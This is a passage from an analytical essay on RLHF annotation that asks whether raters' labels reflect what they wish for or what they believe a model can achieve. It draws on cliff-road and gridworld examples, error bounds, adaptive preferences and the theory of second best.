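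Researchers could also ask raters to explain their choices. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations with the features their method had found in each pair of responses. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most relevant features, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from the rest. So explanations contain information, but a rater who doesn't mention feasibility may still have considered it.

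### What each reading predicts

Suppose a developer asks the usual question, which response is better, and a rater picks the modest response, B, over the ambitious one, A. The predictions below are inferred from the definitions of the five readings, not from experiments.

| Why she marked B | If both responses were reliable | After news that the model succeeds more often | If the label doesn't count | Two days later | Her own answer |
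|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wishes for B | B | B | B | B | A better version of B |
| She doubts the model can manage A | A | A, if the news is good enough | Perhaps A | B, unless she has learned more about the model | A with safeguards |
| She wants to steer the training | A, if she thinks this answer won't be used in training | Usually B | A | B, unless her view of other raters changes | Whatever moves the model her way |
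| She enjoys endorsing caution | Probably B | Probably B | B, perhaps more often | B | A cautious answer |
| She has no settled view | A or B | A or B | A or B | Often a different choice | Little or nothing |

The reliability question separates raters who wish for B from those who doubt the model can do A, but a strategic rater may switch to A just as a doubter would. News about the model helps distinguish these two, because a doubter responds to it, while a strategic rater who is offsetting other raters' labels usually has no reason to. Removing the label's influence is less useful because it removes both the strategic rater's reason to mislead and the doubter's reason to worry about what the model will attempt after training. Either might also keep marking B out of habit, just as people who had trained an AI to split money fairly kept to their habits.

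Expressive choices are the hardest to identify. A rater who enjoys endorsing caution should choose nearly the same answers as one who wants the cautious answer, but she may endorse caution more readily when her label has no consequences. Experiments on voting have produced conflicting results about whether people behave this way, so a result in this column would be weak evidence.

Raters will often have several of these motives, so the results will describe groups better than individuals. Suppose 60% of one random group mark the modest response as the one to train towards, but only 35% of another random group choose it when both responses are reliable. Apart from sampling error, at least 25% of such raters would answer the two questions differently. The true share could be higher, because some raters may switch in the opposite direction, which would shrink the gap between the groups.

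### Costs and suggestive questions

An experiment of this kind is affordable, but it would need more than nine or ten people per group. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in the share of labels choosing the ambitious response. Each group would need about 384 labels if they were independent, but labels from the same person tend to be alike. If each rater gives 20 labels with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs 2.9 times as many labels, which would take about 56 raters.

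Two groups would then give 2,240 labels. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars or more per comparison, the labels would cost $2,240 to $22,400 or more, not including any payment for the extra questions. The same raters can take part in the test of whether labels count, if the developer assigns the two changes independently. Testing whether news about the model has a different effect when labels count would take many more raters.

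Long training sessions would raise the cost. Participants in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took about twice as long when they learned a rule as when they didn't, and earned $7.50 instead of $3.75. A developer could limit the cost by asking a random 2% of raters the extra questions and using their answers to estimate how strongly doubts affect the other 98%.

A bigger problem is that the questions may create the distinction they are meant to measure. A rater who has never thought about the model's abilities may start to when a developer asks her to estimate its success rate. If she sees the reliability question next to the training question, she may assume her answers should differ, much as customers could tell which of the two columns should have the higher number.

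Developers can measure this effect by asking some raters only the ordinary question, others only one of the new ones, and the rest all of them. If the training and reliability questions get the same answers from separate groups but different answers from raters who see both, asking both together probably caused the difference. Raters should estimate the success rate after choosing, except for one random group that estimates it first. Any difference between that group's choices and the other raters' would show how much estimating first makes people think about feasibility.

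The developer should also interview a few raters about how they understand each question. *Cognitive interviews guide design of a new CAM patient expectations questionnaire* reports that such interviews made the questions in a survey on complementary medicine clearer. "It would work every time" could mean that the program never crashes, or that it also does what the shop needs. A rater who takes it to mean only that the program never crashes may still choose the list because she doubts the program would do what the shop needs, and the developer would wrongly record that doubt as a wish.

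The results may also depend on whether raters are judging responses to their own requests or to someone else's. *Effects of Situation Involvement on Consumers' Use of Standards in Satisfaction/Dissatisfaction Processes* found that customers compare a product with different brands and products depending on how involved they are in the situation. A paid rater reading a stranger's request might judge the response by what chatbots usually do, while the shop owner might judge it by what her own records need. A developer who wants to know about both paid raters and users would need to run the experiment with both, because a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

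## When does labelling for what the model can manage train a better model?

A developer who has separated what raters wish for from what they think the model can do still has to choose which to train on. The developer can set aside whose goals should count, pick one goal, and compare by that goal the models that different labels would produce.

### The cliff road with the goal held fixed

Take the cliff road example from Dandekar and colleagues with the same values as before: 10 for the drive along the cliff, 6 for the long road and −20 for a crash. Suppose the car can always manage the long road. If the trained car completes the cliff road with probability q, sending it that way is worth

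10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

which is more than 6 only when q is above about 0.87.

| Trained car's real success rate on the cliff road | Result if labels favour the cliff road | Result if labels favour the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 6 |

The rater wishes for the cliff road in every row. Labels that express this wish train the better car in the top two rows and the worse one in the bottom two. If she doubts a car that succeeds 95% of the time and marks the long road, the car loses 2.5 points. The loss is 11 points if she trusts a car that succeeds only half the time and marks the cliff road.

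Dandekar and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general standard for what raters should believe. Let π_B be the policy that training produces from the labels of a rater with beliefs B, and let J be a policy's expected total reward, judged by the rater's real goal. The ideal beliefs are those that maximize J(π_B).

Whether a belief is ideal under this standard depends on its results, so a false belief can be ideal. On this pair of roads, a rater who thinks the car succeeds 20% of the time gives the same label as one who correctly estimates 50%, and that label trains the better car.

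### Older evidence from limited agents

Researchers had found similar effects in systems that learn without raters. In *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. One move in ten is random. The Q-learning method scores each action as if the agent would always choose the best move afterwards, and it learns a path along the edge. Another method, Sarsa, accounts for the random moves and learns a longer path further from the cliff. Sarsa scores higher during learning because random moves sometimes send the Q-learning agent over the edge.

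If a random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions, each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of falling, and ten such steps carry about a 22% chance. That is an expected loss of more than 20 points, whereas walking two rows further from the edge adds only four steps. The cautious path is better only while the agent still makes random moves. If those gradually died out, both methods would end up with the path along the edge.

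In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether a designer should give a limited agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms on a grid with a dark room in the middle. The bird couldn't tell the two positions inside the room apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The researchers then added a penalty for places where the bird predicted badly and a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. The bird now took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138, compared with 0.0903 for the best bird that avoided the room.

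In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. Giving the bird a different reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to find any worm on that grid.

These experiments make it quite believable that a limited system can serve a goal better when its training signal allows for its limits. However, Sorg and colleagues found their rewards by trying many in simulation and counting the worms. A rater has to guess the system's limits without seeing the model that each possible label would produce.

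### How much can a mistaken belief cost?

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong guess. They discount the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the value a rater places on an action is off by ε from the value she would place on it under ideal beliefs, then

loss ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

An error of 1 point can therefore cost at most 3.3 points when γ is 0.7, and at most 100 when γ is 0.99.

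The proof starts with a rater who misjudges one action in one state. If her error doesn't change which action looks best, the policy stays the same and nothing is lost. If it does, the action she now favours must really have been within ε of the best one, because an error of ε couldn't have closed a wider gap. For example, suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9.2, and she overrates the worse one by 1 point. It now looks like 10.2, so the agent takes it and gives up 0.8. The agent can lose at most ε each time it reaches that state. At worst it is there on every step, and the losses add up to

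ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

This argument assumes that the rater's ideal values are the true values of the trained policy, which the definition of ideal beliefs doesn't guarantee. Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 0, and training always picks whichever action the rater values more. If she values them at 5.1 and 5, training produces the best policy, so her beliefs count as ideal. But if she values the better action at 4.9, only 0.2 below its ideal value, the agent takes the worse one and loses 10 points each time, even though the bound on the loss is 0.2.

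For an agent without limits, this requirement is quite restrictive. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) points out that if an agent always takes the action that a set of values ranks highest, those values match what the agent achieves only if they are optimal. If an agent's limits are fixed, the developer can treat its slips as part of the world, as if the road were icy, and work out the best policy for that world. The values of that policy are then both true and optimal, and the rater's errors can be measured against them. This is harder to do for a language model, because its abilities change as it trains.

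The corollary that extends the bound to several errors also fails when a rater misjudges two actions in the same state in opposite directions. Suppose the actions are worth 10 and 8.5. If she underrates the better one by 1 and overrates the worse one by 1, they look like 9 and 9.5. The agent takes the worse action and loses 1.5 on that step, although neither error was larger than 1. If this happened on every step with γ at 0.7, the total loss would be 5, while the corollary allows only 3.3. A proposition in the appendix covers errors that change the choice in several separate states, but not two errors in one state.

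Singh and Yee had already proved a bound that does allow for this:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the value of any action. The factor of two arises because the best action can be undervalued while another is overvalued. In the example, the limit becomes 6.7, and the loss of 5 falls within it. Later papers keep the factor of two, including *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (2019).

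With this correction, and if the ideal values are also true, the main conclusion still holds: a small error in a rater's beliefs can cause only a limited loss. But the limit may be too loose to be reassuring for long tasks. With γ at 0.99, an error of 1 point could in principle cause a loss of 200 points.

### The gridworld results

Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations that varied how capable the rater thought the agent was, using a seven-by-seven grid, a discount factor of 0.7 and 20 random seeds. They gave the agents four levels of noise, where zero means the agent never slips and higher numbers mean it slips more.

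| Agent's noise | Belief that led to the highest return | Was the belief accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent is perfect | Yes |
| 0.1 | The agent is perfect | No, slightly too optimistic |
| 0.3 | The agent has a noise of 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | The agent has a noise of 0.5 | Yes |

At the two higher noise levels, raters who knew the agent's limits trained modestly better agents than raters who assumed it was perfect. Underrating the agent did far more damage than overrating it. With a perfect agent, the return fell from 7.92 when the rater knew it was perfect to between 1.71 and 3.49 when the rater thought it was noisy, a loss of 56% to 78%.

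The experiment supports adjusting labels for what a system can do only when the system's limits are substantial. It also gives developers a reason to worry about raters who are too pessimistic. For a developer who didn't know how noisy an agent in this grid was, telling raters to assume it was perfect would have been a reasonable choice.

That advice could be very bad elsewhere. In the cliff road example, too much trust lost 11 points and too much doubt only 2.5, because a crash was so much worse than a slow journey. The safer mistake depends on how bad a failure is and how much a success gains, so one set of gridworld results can't show whether optimism or pessimism is safer for other tasks.

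The result at a noise of 0.1 is harder to explain, because a false belief led to better training than the accurate one. The agent's slips may have been too rare to change which actions were best. A rater who expects perfection may also see larger differences between clips, because she doesn't expect later mistakes to wipe out the advantage of a good start. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, larger differences would make her labels more consistent and so easier to learn from.

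The discount factor also limits what we can learn from the experiment about long tasks. At 0.7, a prize of 10 that is ten steps away adds only 0.28 to an agent's value. Singh and Yee warn that in such cases a policy that never reaches its goal can have almost as high a value as one that does. A coding agent's work may depend on whether it can finish a job hundreds of steps later, so its raters' beliefs about the distant future could matter much more than they did in the grid.

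The raters in these experiments were also computer programs that followed the belief-based formula exactly. The driving study gives some reason to think that people adjust their choices in the same direction, but it doesn't show that they adjust by the right amount.

### When training misreads a good label

A rater with accurate beliefs can still help train a bad model if the training method is based on a wrong assumption about what her labels mean. Dandekar and colleagues trained their agents with contrastive preference learning, which treats each label as a judgment of regret and adjusts the policy directly. Many developers instead fit a reward model, treating each label as a comparison of the rewards within the clips.

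Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state world to show how badly this can go. An agent waits in a common state where it earns nothing, passes through a middle state where it loses 1 point per step, and reaches a goal where it earns a large reward. It then has to go back and wait again. If the reward is 20 points and the wait lasts 15 steps, the agent earns 19 points in each 17-step round, or about 1.1 per step.

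A rater compares one-step clips that begin in the same state and end in different ones. She correctly sees that the middle state is valuable, because the prize comes next, so she favours clips that end there. The reward within each clip depends only on the shared first state, so it cancels, and her label depends only on what she expects to happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard reward model fitted to enough of these labels learns each state's value as if it were the state's reward. The trained agent then stays in the middle state forever and collects −1 on every step, the worst possible average in this world.

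The rater's labels were sensible, and a training method that treated them as advice about which step to take next could have used them well. So a developer who encourages raters to consider what a model can do later also needs a training method designed for labels made that way. This matters mainly for long tasks, since most chat training doesn't account for later turns.

### What should developers tell raters?

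Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to show raters representative examples of how the system currently behaves, so that they don't have to rely on its reputation or their imagination. The examples have to be representative by design, and a handful may not be enough. Suppose a model writes working database programs nine times in ten, and the shop owner sees five attempts chosen at random. There is about an 8% chance that at least two fail. If she judges by that sample alone, she will estimate the success rate at 60% or lower, below the 73% at which she would choose the program. If every rater sees the same misleading five, all their labels could shift together. Showing each rater different examples, or a success rate measured over hundreds of attempts, would reduce this risk.

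A more serious problem is that a model's current behaviour may not predict its behaviour after training. The gridworld avoided this because each agent's noise was a fixed limit. Suppose the shop owner's model now succeeds at half of its programs, but would succeed at 90% if training rewarded it for writing them. By her earlier calculation, the list of steps is the better choice at the current rate and the program is better at the higher one. If she judges by what she has seen, she marks the list, so training doesn't reward the model for writing programs. It keeps failing half the time, which makes her choice look correct.

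If she had assumed a 90% success rate, she would have marked the program, and that belief would also have come true. Each belief is accurate about the model it helps to produce, but only one leads to the better model. Dandekar and colleagues' standard handles this case correctly because it compares the results of training, but their practical advice could lead raters to the worse outcome. Developers who expect a model to improve could show raters its current success rate and a forecast, and update both with each new version. The forecast would have to be honest, because if a developer promised 90% and the model reached only 50%, the model would attempt programs it can't write.

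Dandekar and colleagues distinguish between calibrating raters' beliefs and manipulating them. Representative examples help a rater judge the model accurately, while showing her only the model's best work would push her toward the labels the developer wants. But their own standard doesn't rule out manipulation. At a noise of 0.1, the raters who trained the best agent wrongly believed it was perfect, so a developer who cared only about results would have had a reason to mislead them.

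The developer could try to get the same labels without deceiving raters by asking them to choose as if the agent would make no mistakes, while telling them how often it does. But people may not fully set their doubts aside on request, as responses to the "immediate outcomes" question from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggested.

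## Should alignment learn what people wish for or what they think is achievable?

In the cliff road example, labels that accounted for the car's limits produced a better car whenever the car was bad at driving along cliffs. Someone therefore has to account for those limits, but it doesn't have to be the rater. A developer could ask raters only what they wish for and find out separately what the model can do.

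### Measuring ability without asking raters

A developer can measure how often a model's database programs work, to within about three percentage points, by running a thousand of them on copies of old records. The shop owner may have seen five attempts, or none, but she knows better than anyone how much she would value a working program. So it seems sensible to ask her about that value and to measure the success rate.

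But the developer's tests cover only the jobs that somebody thought of testing. The shop owner may expect trouble because she knows that half of her old records have the date in the wrong column. This is useful information, but the developer can't recover it from a label that favours the list of steps, so the owner would have to write it down.

Reinforcement learning also makes some allowance for failure without any help from raters, because the model tries things and the reward model scores each attempt. Suppose the model's programs work 80% of the time. With the shop owner's values (10 for a working program, −5 for a failed one and 6 for the list), an attempt is worth 7 on average, so the model should write programs. If the reward model has learned those values, attempts earn

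0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

and training favours them over the list. Now suppose raters have already marked working programs down from 10 to 7 because they expect failures. Attempts then earn

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−5) = 4.6

and training favours the list. The raters and the training process have both subtracted for the same failures. In this setting, a rater who carefully allows for the model's limits makes the result worse, even though her estimate is exactly right.

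This argument works only if the reward model can distinguish a working program from a broken one. If it gives both a 10, attempts score highly no matter how often they fail. The argument is also weaker for direct preference optimization, which usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't score the model's new attempts. Any information about how likely an attempt is to fail must then come from those comparisons.

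Labels can also outlast the model that raters had in mind. Anthropic published the work behind its HH-RLHF comparisons in 2022, and Movva and colleagues were still analysing them in 2026. If raters marked ambitious answers down because they doubted the models of the time, nobody can correct those labels, since the data don't include what raters thought the models could do. Developers can collect new labels on the current model, as Lambert recommends, but this costs money.

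### Sour grapes

Low expectations might even change what a rater wants. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in the early 1980s in *Sour grapes*, an essay on utilitarianism. Someone who went only by the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, yet he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive. In his book *Sour Grapes*, he argued that if people's wants adapt without end, anything we do will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them can't guide us. If a developer released a weak model and asked people what they wanted only after they had stopped hoping for more, it could get excellent ratings.

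According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, Amartya Sen documented a similar pattern among people living in deprivation, who may lower their expectations to cope. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences, including some that women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. She describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women simply had to put up with it.

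These cases are much more serious than a choice between chatbot answers, but they show that adaptation can vary in depth. Vasanti disliked the abuse all along, but her idea of what she could demand had shrunk. The fox, by contrast, stopped wanting the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, this change happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

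The shop owner knows that she would love a working program but marks the list anyway. If a developer asks what she would choose if both responses were reliable, she'll say the program, whereas a rater who has talked herself out of wanting programs will say the list.

Adaptive preferences are a reason to distrust wishes as well as ordinary labels. Asking raters to imagine a perfect model may not be enough if they have never seen a model do the job. It would be better to let them use a working program before asking. Some may still prefer to move the records by hand, and it's hard to see why a developer should overrule them. Nussbaum tries to limit paternalism in a similar way. She argues that politics should aim to make people able to do certain things and let them choose whether to do them.

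### Wishing for an answer that doesn't exist

Suppose a user asks what a share will cost next week. One response names a price and the other explains that nobody can know it. A rater who wishes for the price may reward the response that names one, and a model trained on such labels learns to make prices up. This is a real risk, because participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred false answers to refusals.

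However, the rater in this example has misapplied her own wish. She wants the correct price, and an invented one is useless or even harmful to her. If she asked herself whether she wanted a model that regularly invents prices, she would pick the honest response. She can easily recognise an invented share price as a guess, but she often can't tell when a plausible program has a hidden fault. If she knows that models fail at such programs, she has a reason to suspect this one, and her suspicion may protect users better than her wish does.

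Dandekar and colleagues make the most careful argument for having raters consider what a system can do, but they concede that raters should assume perfect behavior if they can give unlimited labels without error and the agent can learn any policy. Their case therefore depends on labels being scarce or noisy, or on the agent having limits that training can't remove. Real training usually involves all of these, but to very different degrees. Training won't fix a robot's poor turning circle, whereas a language model's weakness at database programs may disappear with the next version.

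### The theory of the second best

A wish can also mislead developers when a model can satisfy only part of it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is usually no longer desirable, even where it's still possible.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains that the theorem applies well beyond economics. Suppose we want to make F(x₁, …, xₙ) as large as possible, where each x is some feature of the options, and a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 limits which features can go together. At the best point, every feature i satisfies

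Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

Here Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change as feature i increases. The left side is how much of feature n would make up for losing a little of feature i, and the right side is how much of n we can get by giving up that much of i. If an obstacle keeps the two sides unequal for one feature, the best remaining option generally has them unequal for the others too.

Wiens quotes a simpler illustration from the political theorist Robert Goodin. In it, your ideal car is a new silver Rolls, but the dealer has none. You may well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford shares two features with your ideal and the Mercedes shares none.

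The shop owner's case works in much the same way. Let a be the share of the job that a program does without stopping for her to check, and q the chance that a fully automatic program works. Suppose the result is worth

6 + 4a − 15(1 − q)a²

to her. This matches her earlier values at both ends, with 6 for doing everything by hand and 15q − 5 for full automation.

| Chance that full automation works (q) | Best share to automate | Value of the best share | Value of full automation |
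|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | Two-thirds | 7.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | About a quarter | 6.5 | 2.5 |

A developer who knew only that her ideal was a reliable, fully automatic program might keep the automation and accept some loss of reliability. If q is 0.5, this would be much worse than giving her the list.

*On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* (Schwarz) argues that the theorem of second best shows less than people sometimes think. The theorem concerns the ratios between features that trade off against each other and whose values are not independent. If we describe the options by the things that matter in themselves, and more of each is always better, it still seems right to get as close to the ideal as possible. The shop owner wants safe records and free evenings, not automation for its own sake, and when programs are unreliable, automating a quarter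 of the job gets her closest to what she wants. *Assessing ideal theories* (Wiens, 2016) likewise concludes that the second best is not, in general, a compelling objection to using an ideal as a target.

Developers can therefore keep wishes as the goal if they collect them in enough detail. Besides knowing that the shop owner would pick a perfect program, they need to know how she values results that fall short of it, including failed attempts.

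### What people would want if they knew more

Even a complete record of raters' present wishes might be the wrong thing to train on. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are a fair guide to what they would enjoy, but not to what they would consider right if they thought about the law and the writers.

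Economists and philosophers have made several well-known attempts to define a better-informed wish. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that a person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what the fully informed person would want her actual self to want, rather than what she would choose for herself. These definitions could lead to different choices for the shop owner. If she knew everything about databases, she could repair a faulty program in minutes, so she would happily take it. But she might still want her actual self, who can't repair it, to take the list.

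In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they want to be, and it would act where those wishes agree.

Nobody can observe these idealized people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice. A developer can test part of the idea by telling the shop owner that she must account for every change to her records and seeing whether she switches to the list. But this only works when her wish depends on a fact she didn't know. If she takes up programming and comes to love automation, her new wish isn't a better-informed version of the old one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to decide which should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026)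 warns that training on a snapshot of changing preferences can misrepresent people's longer-term commitments.

Idealizing raters' wishes also gives developers an excuse to ignore feedback they dislike. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values behind people's biased answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse the power to correct those answers by removing inconvenient feedback. A developer that wanted a cheap and cautious model could always claim that raters who asked for more would have agreed with it on reflection. It is probably more useful to give raters better information than to have developers estimate what informed raters would wish for.

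### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They argue that much of RLHF already works like this, although it is described in terms of preferences. When a rater judges how harmless a response is, she is applying a standard rather than expressing her own tastes as a user.

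For a general assistant, they suggest that the standard should include being uncertain about what a person wants, helping her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and respecting both her values and other people's. A good human contractor does roughly this. If a shop owner asked him to move ten years of records, he would tell her how often programs for the job go wrong, copy the records first, and let her choose between a risky program and a tedious list. A model that did the same wouldn't have to guess how cautious she is.

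This answer is attractive, and it removes some of the pressure to choose between wishes and feasibility judgments. But a rater who applies the standard still needs to know what the model can do, just as a contractor who can't write reliable programs shouldn't offer to write one. People will also disagree about what a good assistant is. Some shop owners would find the contractor's questions irritating and want him to start work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive standard and think society will have to decide on one together.

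### What is the rater's job?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. The rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to look at. She may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or she may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, as a member of a group that represents the public.

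Coyne doesn't discuss raters' beliefs about what a model can do, but each job has fairly clear implications for them:

| The rater's job | What her label should report | What she should do with her doubts about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | What the designers would choose | Replace them with the designers' estimate |
| Giving evidence about facts | Whether this program works, for example | State them separately, so that developers can check them against tests |
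| Giving evidence about what people want | What users wish for | Leave them out |
| Exercising authority | What the model should be allowed to do | Take them into account, after learning the measured success rate |

OpenAI's designers gave InstructGPT's raters the first job. Coyne quotes the designers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the designers wanted cautious programs, a rater who marked the list was doing her job well, even if she wished for something else.

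In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of responses, how many out of ten people would prefer each one. This wording made it clear that raters were to report other people's preferences, not their own, so someone who liked a response could still estimate that only two in ten would prefer it. An existing reward model matched these estimates less well when a question had several good answers (a correlation of 0.57) than when it had one (0.80). The estimates came from only three people, so they may not match what a larger group would choose.

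Authority is harder to establish. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has none, and that a group has it only if its members are a random or representative sample and the designers accept their decisions. Few groups of paid raters meet these conditions. When a group does, developers can't simply adjust the labels to remove its members' caution, because the group is there partly to decide how much risk a model should take. They can still correct the group's factual mistakes before it decides.

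Coyne warns that unclear instructions produce a mixture of labels from raters who each understood the task differently. A vague word like "better" can cause this. Developers may also misdescribe the labels. If raters marked ambitious answers down because they thought the model was weak, a developer who says people wanted a cautious assistant is shifting responsibility for its own decision onto the raters.

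### Recording wishes and feasibility separately

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and giving each a process that suits it. Wishes and feasibility are good candidates for this split. People who resemble the model's users would say how much they value each result, including failures. The developer would measure q, the share of attempts at which each version of the model succeeds. Training would then combine these values with q, as in the shop owner's original calculation.

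When the model improves, the developer only has to update q, and people's recorded wishes stay the same. With ordinary labels, the developer would have to collect new ones and hope that raters had noticed the improvement.

The developer should avoid counting failures twice. If the reward model detects failed programs and scores the model's own attempts, training already accounts for q, so the developer should use the wishes without adjusting them for q. The calculation with q is meant for cases where the reward model can't detect the failures or the training method doesn't score new attempts.

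Recording what raters wish for separately from what they think a model can do would also require new data, because developers can't separate the two in existing labels without further assumptions. Asking raters about both may make them exaggerate the difference. These practical problems seem manageable for a developer willing to pay for some extra questions, but some of the remaining decisions are not practical ones.

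People differ in how much they mind failure. Suppose a second shop owner has no backup, so a failed program is worth −50 to her instead of −5. She should choose the program over the list only if it works more than 93% of the time, while the first owner needs only 73%. With a success rate of 90%, the first is better off with the program and the second with the list. If the developer averages their values, an attempt is worth 6.25 and the list 6, so the model writes programs for both. The second owner then gets an attempt worth 4 to her instead of a list worth 6. Asking each user about backups would help, but sometimes a model has to act without asking.

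The calculation also treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to a guaranteed moderate loss. Many sensible people would prefer extra protection against the worst case, and measuring q more precisely won't show whether they should get it. The developer also has to choose whether to use the model's current success rate or the one it might reach if training rewarded it for trying. Somebody must also decide whether to record people's wishes as they are now or after they have learned more and tried the alternatives.

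Coyne admits that separate processes leave open how much weight each should get, and suggests asking whether designers, evidence or a representative group should settle that question too. Evidence can settle the success rate and, if it covers users' preferences, how much they mind a failure. Evidence alone can't settle how large a risk a model may take with a stranger's records, because reasonable people will still disagree after seeing all the figures. Coyne would leave matters of style mostly to the designers and give politically controversial matters to a representative group. Risks to other people's records probably fall between the two, and closer to the politically controversial matters when the people who bear the losses had no say in the design.
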